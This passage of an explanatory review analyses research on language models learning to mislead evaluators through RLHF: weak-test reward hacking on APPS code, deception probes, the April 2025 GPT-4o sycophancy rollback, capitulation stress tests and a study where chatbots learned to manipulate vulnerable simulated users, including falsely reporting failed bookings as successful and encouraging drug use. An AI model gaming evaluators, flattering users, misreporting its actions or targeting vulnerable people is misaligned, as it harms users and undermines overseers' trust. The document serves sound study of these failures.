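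This defence works better for the task-specific reward model than for the general one. The task-specific model learned from judges who couldn't see the story, though they had the quotation checker and, in some conditions, an opposing debater. The general model learned from Chatbot Arena users, who wrote the prompts and could see everything in them, so hiding the passage from that model doesn't imitate those users' situation. Human judges' limited time also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the *policy*. A company might do that to save money, but its model would then get questions it can't answer, and most developers would want to fix that if they noticed.

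In its reply, the team also defended the word "unintended". It had not prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving people. It had chosen a flawed reward, but argued that training on an exploitable reward isn't the same as deliberately eliciting misbehaviour, since every reward learned from human preferences can be exploited. The team called the experiment a "model organism", an AI system deliberately built with a flaw so that researchers can study it. It accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line in different places.

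Chandna and colleagues, by contrast, think a setup in which the policy can rarely succeed honestly belongs with the experiments that induce deception by design, whatever its designers intended. They also think the missing passages are more likely to be bugs than deliberate choices, because the paper never mentions them.

Both sides have a point, because researchers can introduce a flaw deliberately without intending its result. There is no sign that Wen's team tried to make a model deceive people. But the term "model organism" is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim to novelty, which was that it studied a standard RLHF pipeline. A model organism shows what can happen under chosen conditions, rather than what usually happens in standard practice. For anyone deciding how much to worry about RLHF, the experimenters' intentions matter less than how often real training resembles these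 conditions.

### A reward that cannot check facts

The reanalysis did not touch the human results, so they still stand as a measurement. People with the passage in front of them accepted wrong answers far more often after RLHF than before. The policy had never received feedback from these people. It had learned to satisfy a reward model that scored arguments without access to the facts, and the same tactics worked on readers who had the facts but little time. The exploit therefore carried over from the reward model to people, which an audit of the reward model can't show.

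The experiment is weaker evidence about the source of the problem. In the loan example, the reward model learns a blind spot that the raters have, whereas much of the blindness here came from training code that hid the passage from the reward model. Chatbot Arena's users may well have preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, but with the passage hidden, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from their preferences. When the passage was restored, a policy trained with a reward model based on the same kind of preferences answered correctly more often.

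So the reported effect sizes are not reliable estimates for ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues consider them "significantly inflated". That seems likely for this task, though the amount of inflation is unknown. They don't dispute that models have an incentive to exploit their evaluators, and they note that this incentive has already caused problems in deployed products that learned from users' feedback instead of paid annotators' ratings.

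Conditions like those in the original experiment may still occur by accident. A reward model may have to score a summary of a document too long for it to read, a report on private files it can't open, or a claim about something that happened after its training. If it scores such answers by how well they are argued, the policy has the same incentive as Wen's model. Developers can reduce that incentive by giving the reward model the source or a tool for checking quotations, and by removing training questions that the policy has no means of answering.

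The missing experiment would train policies with and without the passage, changing nothing else, and then give their wrong answers to new evaluators with three minutes each. If the false positive rate rose even when both the policy and the reward model could read the whole passage, the case against ordinary RLHF would be much stronger. If it rose only when the passage was missing, the main problem would be that the reward model couldn't check answers against it.

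## The programming experiment: learning to pass the tests evaluators write

Wen and colleagues also ran their experiment on programming problems. The training reward there came from running the model's code, so unlike the reward model in the reading task, it could always check part of the answer. That part was roughly what a person in a hurry would check.

The problems came from APPS, a public collection of difficult algorithmic exercises. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and a set of unit tests, with an average of 34 tests per problem. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. The people who wrote the tests had no time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

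### A rater written down as a rule

The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so it ran a pilot study to see how evaluators judged code. The evaluators relied mostly on simple tests they wrote themselves, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complex inputs such as large integers. To imitate this habit, the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

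The reinforcement learning in this half of the study used no human ratings, so "RLHF" describes it only loosely. But the rule serves the same purpose as a generic rater model, and it is much easier to inspect than a neural network. It misses any error that shows up only on harder inputs.

The researchers later compared the two-test rule with their evaluators' actual verdicts and found a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Two evaluators' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63, and verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49. So the rule predicted an evaluator's verdict better than the program's correctness did, and almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

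A model could predict an evaluator's verdict better than another person does, though, because each evaluator makes some random errors. If every verdict combines a shared judgment with an independent error of the same typical size, a perfect model of the shared judgment would correlate with a single evaluator at √0.63, or 0.79. The rule therefore missed a good part of the shared judgment, probably because evaluators also read the code.

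The paper describes the pilot as a study of "our subjects", so some of the students whose habits shaped the rule may also have judged the final programs. If so, the experiment shows that an exploit learned from a rule works on the people the rule describes, but gives less evidence about how it would work on other people. The rule still contained no information about any individual student.

### Why correctness need not rise

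A correct program always gets the reward, because the two tests are part of the full set. The only errors are rewards for incorrect programs, so one might expect training on this rule to make correct programs more common too.

Whether training raises correctness depends on the problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model always solves 35% of the problems and never fully solves the rest, but a quarter of its programs for the unsolved problems pass the two simple tests. The formula for the optimal policy at β = 2 raises that quarter to 71%. Correctness stays at 35%, but a person with two simple tests would catch far fewer of the wrong programs. The model would improve on problems it solves only some of the time, so correctness would fail to rise only if such problems were rare or if real training fell well short of the formula.

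### Ten students with ten minutes each

The team first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, an open model for writing code, to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then used reinforcement learning with the two-test reward to train it on 2,165 problems.

The human evaluation began with 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python, and ten were kept after a trial round. Those who seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts were dropped, as were those who were very careless, for example by writing a test in the wrong format and then blaming the program. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on any input. The interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot.

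After training, evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness improved little. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The arithmetic used for the reading task applies here too. The students' approvals rose by 14.3 points and their errors by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, practically all the additional approvals, on balance, went to wrong programs, and the students approved correct programs about as often as before.

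The statistical evidence is weaker than in the reading task because there were only ten evaluators. Error rates rose for nine of them, and a test of whether the average rise could be due to chance gave p = 0.049, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more varied inputs, so reduced evaluator effort can't explain the change.

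The payment scheme was odd but probably did not produce the result either. Evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $4 for one given with 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%, and an answer of "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from admitting doubt. The scheme rewarded bluffing, but equally for approvals and rejections. Most of the added approvals of wrong programs also came with 75% confidence. The researchers suspect that the student evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

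### Passing tests that nobody had written yet

In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator wrote four tests for a program the trained model had written. The program passed all four, and the evaluator was 100% sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests.

If the evaluator had drawn four tests at random from the full set, a program with a 26.8% pass rate would have passed all four about 0.5% of the time (0.268⁴). The evaluator's tests were clearly much easier than the set as a whole. Two other examples follow the same pattern.

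| Share of full tests the program passed | Evaluator's tests, all passed | Chance of passing that many random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 26.8% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 32.6% | 3 | 3.5% |
| 44.7% | 3 | 8.9% |

The starting model's programs for these problems also failed, but evaluators caught them. Its program in the last example passed 34.2% of the full tests and failed the first test the evaluator wrote. Its program in the second example passed 58.1%, which made it the better of the two, but an evaluator could see from the code that it had missed a condition. The paper is inconsistent or unclear about the first example, giving the 26.8% figure once beside a starting-model program that passed 58.3% of the full tests and once beside one that passed none.

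These examples show what the trained model could exploit, but not how often it did so, because the researchers picked them to illustrate their findings. The evaluators wrote their tests during the evaluation, after training had ended, and the model had no access to them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned "to predict and hack" such tests.

Training rewarded programs that worked on easy inputs, and people who write a few tests in ten minutes choose easy inputs. Because the evaluators chose similar tests, the model did not have to predict what any one of them would choose. Five more evaluators with the same habits would also have approved the program, whereas one test chosen at random from the full set would have had a 73% chance of exposing its errors.

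### Code that is harder to read

Evaluators could also read the program, but this became less useful after training. The trained model's wrong programs contained fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) than the starting model's. They also scored higher on cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a program, which grows with every condition or loop. In one pair of programs, the starting model put its main logic in a short function called "check", where evaluators easily found the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper function, so evaluators relied on running tests, which the program passed.

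The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. One problem describes a queue at a cinema, where each person holds a 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note and a ticket costs 25. The program must determine whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The starting model's program read the entries one and two places back in the queue without checking that they existed, and evaluators noticed at once. The trained model's program checked first and, although it was still wrong, passed all five tests its evaluator wrote.

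The reward can explain the second change, because a program that crashes on a simple input gets no reward. It can't directly explain the first, because the two-test rule depends only on the code's outputs, so a tangled program and a tidy one with the same outputs get the same reward. The model therefore can't have learned to write confusing code from the approval of confused readers. It may have learned to patch particular cases with extra conditions, which helps on simple tests and makes code messier. Or it may have lost the tidy style that the starting model copied from human solutions, because nothing in the reward preserved it.

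This result makes it harder to infer intention from a model's behaviour. The reward did not depend on whether anybody could read the code, yet training still produced obscure code that hid a bug and so looked like concealment.

### Cut prompts and short programs

The training code is another possible cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues found that it also cut off programming prompts, after 384 tokens. They put the share of affected prompts at roughly 30% in one place and 35% in another, whereas cutting off the reading prompts had made 86–89% of those questions unanswerable. The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which is shorter than some reference solutions.

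Both limits could make code less readable. A program that exceeds the length limit loses its ending and usually fails, so reinforcement learning would favour dense code that fits. A model that has seen only part of a problem might add conditions to cover requirements it can't see. The length limit explains the missing helper functions better than it explains the extra complexity, since conditions and loops also use tokens.

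Chandna and colleagues examined this experiment's code and data and confirmed that the published starting model solved about 35% of the problems, close to the original figure. They didn't run a corrected version of the experiment, but wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect in the programming task.

Two good reasons support that view. The starting model worked under the same limits, so truncated prompts can explain a change only through their effect on training. The reward also still depended on testing every program against real inputs.

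The best evidence comes from a control experiment in the original study, which trained another version of the model with a reward for passing every APPS test instead of two. Student evaluators then judged its programs for 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. The students also became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence better matched whether those verdicts were right. If this run used the same token limits, which seems likely, then the weak reward, and not the limits alone, made wrong programs convincing.

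The experiment's realism is open to question, because a developer with 34 tests for a problem would normally use all of them. The two-test reward represents cases where a developer has nothing better than a quick human check. The experiment is informative about RLHF to the extent that raters judge code by what amounts to a few easy tests.

### A probe for deception

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the trained model's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. Papadatos and Freedman also used a probe to detect sycophancy.

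The method came from earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. To build that probe, researchers took the difference between the model's internal numbers for two short dialogues, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it is not. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores a program by how far the model's internal numbers for that program lie along it. On a sleeper agent, this separated flawed programs from sound ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen flawed program higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

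The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward, even though the team had replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, searched over many settings, and reported the best score it found. Choosing the best score this way tends to make a method look better than it is.

The researchers conclude that success at detecting deliberately induced deception does not carry over to the unintended kind. That is true of this probe, but the two models differ in more than how their faults arose. A sleeper agent has something like an internal switch, since it writes good or bad code depending on the trigger. The other model writes every program to pass simple tests, and sometimes the program is right. It may not represent which of its programs are wrong. If it doesn't, this kind of monitoring would fail even with a perfect deception probe, because there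 would be no signal to detect.

Probes have improved on related tasks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that earlier probes, trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. The paper describes deception learned through reward as a harder case, but its experiments found no consistent gap between reward-trained and instructed deception. An apparent difference did not reappear in matched pairs of models from other families.

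### Weak tests and hindsight in later studies

Researchers now also study code training with weak tests directly, usually without human evaluators. *AceReason-Nemotron*, a 2025 study of reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, mixed in problems whose tests let wrong solutions pass, some of them from another project's public training set. Accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly partway through training. Such tests therefore get into real training data by accident, and they can do more damage than in Wen's experiment, where accuracy stalled.

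*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared a small Qwen model trained on a benchmark's original tests with the same model trained on harder ones. Auditing the tests before training let the researchers predict which problems would produce falsely rewarded programs. But when they reviewed those programs under rules settled by human judges, they could confirm only about 48% as wrong. The rest had failed a stricter standard, with no confirmed error in the code. Some of the "wrong" programs that Wen's students approved may also have been nearly right, since failing one APPS test in 34 was enough to count as wrong. The worked examples are clearer cases because they failed more than half their tests.

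No published study seems to have repeated the programming design with new human evaluators. The nearest human experiment is in *RLHS* (2025), which had 200 online participants use assistants in marketplace scenarios and rate them, some before and some after learning how their choices had turned out. Participants' satisfaction with an assistant trained by ordinary RLHF fell sharply with hindsight. An assistant trained on simulated hindsight scored slightly lower at first, but did better on later satisfaction and on how well it had served people. The study compared two training methods, not one model before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show whether training made bad advice more convincing. But the participants who learned the outcome had a check that the students evaluating programs lacked, because the students never saw the other 30 or so tests.

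## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too flattering. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. Much of what outsiders know about the cause comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

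OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, as a quick partial fix, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

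Users complained mostly about unearned praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

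### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI trains each update on example answers and then with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The model's resulting behaviour depends on how OpenAI weights the signals as well as on what they measure.

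The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI did not describe the primary signal, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a reward model trained on paid annotators' ratings.

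Changes that look harmless separately can add up, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the old reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a candid one, and each of three changes moves the gap by 0.2 in favour of flattery. If the starting model flatters 20% of the time, the formula for the optimal policy at β = 10 puts flattery at 0.2% of answers under the old reward and about 1% after any one change. With all three changes, flattery scores 0.1 higher than candour and rises to 40% of answers. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but it also evaluates the combined model, so it had a chance to notice the combined effect.

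Memory could also have contributed, by giving the model information about the person it was answering. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave models a profile of the user, inappropriate agreement increased by anywhere from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model related to the one in the incident. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the user's profile from the question, the average increase fell from 7 points to 2.4. These experiments make OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible, but they don't show what memory did in April 2025, because the users were invented and the profiles were placed where models would notice them.

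### Why testing did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to flag a model for praising a bad plan when an ordinary user asked for praise.

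OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. But the new training reward also came from clicks. If users tend to reward flattery, testing a model on more users will not reveal the problem, because those users share the weakness that the model learned to exploit. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned about losing an independent audit in this way.

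According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI gave several candidate versions to users, and the one staff called HH performed best. Four employees told the two reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH, the updated model, was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said that the team had opened an internal chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if those discussions never became a formal test result, but the employees' account makes the release harder to excuse.

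OpenAI released the model despite the doubts of a few experts, because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The experts were a more independent check than the numbers because part of their job was to assess whether the model followed the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy whether or not users enjoy it.

### Paid annotators and users

Feedback from paid annotators differs from feedback from users, even when both are pooled into one reward. An annotator usually compares answers to a prompt somebody else wrote and follows instructions about what counts as better, so annotators' ratings reward answers that seem to meet the developer's criteria. The developer can also screen annotators, give them more time, or tell them to prefer a correct answer to a flattering one. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging answers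 to their own questions, without instructions and only when they choose to, so their clicks reward answers that satisfied them.

Annotators and users each notice things the other group misses. An annotator may not know enough to catch an error in a confident legal answer, and can't tell whether the answer would have solved the asker's problem. The user often can, for example when the code she asked for won't run. OpenAI considers user feedback useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user has trouble noticing excessive praise of her own business plan, and her thumbs-up remains unchanged even if the plan fails a year later. If she asks about a quarrel with her sister, her sister doesn't get to rate the answer.

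Pooling many users' clicks doesn't cancel this bias, because each user can reward praise of her own plan.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets gives some support to the distinction between users and annotators. On contested claims about morals and relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 19.6 percentage points among Chatbot Arena's users, 14.7 among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and 3.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers suggest that Arena voters may pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. But on contested factual claims, the margin was larger in HH-RLHF (9.8 points) than in Chatbot Arena (7.8), so real users don't always reward agreement more than paid annotators do. An Arena vote between two answers also isn't the same as a thumbs-up for one.

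### How much the incident shows about user feedback

Approval pooled from a very large number of users plausibly contributed to the behaviour of the update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI, which could see its own training data, said that user feedback had likely amplified the behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams examining HH reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This explanation is also consistent with the experiments on reward models and with the conjecture that people who write their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do.

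OpenAI published no controlled comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward. That would require training the same update with and without the reward and measuring sycophancy in both versions. The rollback doesn't isolate the effect either, because it removed the changes to feedback, memory and data together.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the late-March version, which OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs-up reward was new in April, something else had made the March version sycophantic. But the reward may not have been entirely new. In its first post, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, while in the second it called the reward an addition. The two descriptions could both be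 right if earlier versions had used the feedback differently, but OpenAI didn't explain the discrepancy.

It is also unclear why the public reaction differed so much from the A/B results. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and perhaps most people never minded the flattery. Or perhaps people enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it. OpenAI favoured something like the second explanation. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

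That remedy may not be enough, since HH also did well on how often people came back. A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026) adds to the doubt. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about the study, reports that it included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A reward for long-term loyalty could therefore favour the same behaviour as a reward for clicks. Separating the effect of the feedback from the effects of everything else in a product update requires an experiment, and researchers have run some with simulated users.

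### OpenAI's later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. It published the first sycophancy figures that August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report for the new model. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real traffic and used the score as a reward in training. This method resembles the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues later analysed.

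On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI called these results preliminary and gave no absolute rates, so they don't show how often GPT-5 still flattered people. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to get a good sycophancy score, so a good result on a similar score is weaker evidence than a good result from human judges or a grader that wasn't used in training.

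Later reports focused on a related problem, how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October cut undesirable responses in such conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on its tests of mental health and emotional reliance. These tests don't measure sycophancy directly, but a chatbot that validates everything would do badly on them.

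Commercial pressure has continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly".

### Independent tests of newer models

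In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether current chatbots give way in a long argument. They used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A language model played a confidently mistaken user who never conceded and made a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. They counted a chatbot as giving way only if it asserted the false claim or stereotype in its own voice, without conditions.

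The table shows the number of conversations out of 100 in which each chatbot gave way. It excludes two to eight false-claim conversations per model in which the chatbot's first answer did not state the correct position.

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23 | 63 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39 | 71 | 21 |
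| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | 84 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 91 | 62 |

Few real users would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, so these stress-test results are not rates for everyday use. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, including its own. A human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Even so, the results show that a short test can make a chatbot look much firmer than it is.

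Results vary much more in tests with a single message. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their 14 models no information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a November 2026 article by the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини, describes a German test in which users justified their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour. Chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten, and were more likely to agree in morally grey areas. The models were at least a year old. According to the article, even the newest Gemini falls short, in Google's own tests, of the score Google considers well balanced.

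By contrast, Lee reports that chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' study sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 personal conflicts where most Reddit commenters had blamed the writer. 24 Chasa's *Проучване* gives the example of a person who couldn't find a bin in a park and tied a bag of rubbish to a tree. Most people criticised this, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

These percentages are not reliable evidence of a trend. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that studies define sycophancy differently and rarely ask people whether they perceive it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models' sycophancy also varies substantially depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 is better evidence of improvement because it used one scale for both models, but it covers only those two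 models and relies on the company's own measure.

Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before answering. In 50–89% of the analysed turns where a model gave way, its reasoning still contained the correct position. In the argument about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Teaching the model more facts would not have helped in such cases, because the correct position was already in its reasoning.

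## Simulated users: a general reward that produces targeted manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on user feedback under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to play the users, so they could decide which users would reward a harmful answer and then check whether the chatbot learned to tell those users from the rest. The chatbot learned to do this even when those users made up only 2% of the population.

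### Ratings from invented people

The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In "therapy-talk", a user describes a temptation, such as gambling or smoking, to a therapy chatbot. In "booking-assistance", the chatbot tries to book a flight or hotel, for example, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. In "action-advice", a user asks whether to try something harmful and later reports what happened. In "political-questions", a user asks about a contested topic in a way that reveals an opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none was used twice.

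The chatbot was Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all of these conversations. Another copy of the model served as the rater, except in action-advice, which used GPT-4o mini. The rater read each conversation and scored the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10 as the user would.

The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two answers to the same prompt. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising. Each reply's rating came directly from the simulated user who received it, not from a pooled reward model.

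In the first experiments, harmful replies could win good ratings from every simulated user, and the chatbot began giving them within a few rounds of training. In the therapy-talk setting, one user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was considering stealing medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. In the booking-assistance setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. In action-advice, it left out the risks, and simulated users chose the harmful action much more often. In political-questions, it came to agree with even extreme views. Three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

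### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

Many people who seek help with an addiction would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" ones, who would reward harmful replies, and others who would not. Each conversation opened with notes the chatbot had supposedly made in earlier sessions, giving the user's name, age, job, problem and character traits. The traits suggested that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The rater's instructions also differed. In conversations about overspending, they described gameable users as wanting the chatbot to approve of the spending and other users as wanting it to advise against it.

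Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else acceptable advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group shrank.

The researchers also tested a model trained on simulated users, 10% of whom were gameable, by giving it two sets of notes about the same man. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small hit to get through the week. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise or meditation.

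Ordinary testing can easily miss this targeted manipulation. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰). The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a public toxicity test.

A description like "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. When they removed these descriptions but left clear differences in what users wrote, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the differences were subtle, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but not after two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on how users replied. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations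 with the others, who would not reward it.

In another version, gameable users differed from the others only in their favourite colour, which was red instead of blue. The colour appeared in details such as a red stethoscope cover or a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful. Evidently, a cue doesn't have to describe a weakness as long as it predicts which reply will earn approval.

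### How one rule treats people differently

Training applied the same rule in every conversation, making highly rated replies more likely. But a policy's reply depends on the prompt, and the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately.

Suppose the starting model encourages users 1% of the time, and an encouraging reply scores 1 point more than a cautious one with gameable users and 1 point less with everyone else. If the prompt shows who is gameable, the optimal policy at β = 10 encourages gameable users 99.6% of the time and others almost never. This policy doesn't depend on the share of users who are gameable, though a smaller group provides fewer training examples.

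Without a cue that identifies gameable users, the policy has to treat everyone alike. If 2% of users are gameable, encouragement scores 0.96 points less than caution on average (0.02 − 0.98). Training therefore suppresses encouragement for everyone, so the majority's ratings also protect the gameable users.

An imperfect cue can remove that protection. Suppose 90% of gameable users mention something that only 1% of other users mention. Then 65% of the people who mention it are gameable. Among them all, encouragement scores on average 0.29 points higher than caution, and its share rises from 1% to 16%. The other 35% receive the same treatment, although they would rate encouragement badly.

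A general reward can therefore make a chatbot treat people differently without a stored profile of anyone. The chatbot learns during training which tactics work with which cues, then responds to the cues in a conversation. This makes it less reassuring that pooled ratings contain little information about individuals, because a chatbot's ability to model a particular person depends on the information it has when it answers as well as on its training data. However, the chatbot in this experiment only had to learn two types of user, and the results don't show that it modelled anyone's individual beliefs in detail.

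A pooled reward model could probably produce the same behavior if its input included the same cue, because it could learn that encouragement gets higher ratings when the cue is present. If developers hid the cue from the reward model, its scores would average over both groups and favor caution, which the majority prefers.

Williams and colleagues consider paid annotators less exposed to targeted manipulation, because the chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can learn only tactics that work on annotators on average. The exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves, since what they type reveals something about them.

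The researchers also asked the model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes cited the user's dependence as a reason for the advice. This reasoning is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because the prompt pressed it hard to explain its motives, and such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

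### Safety training and filters

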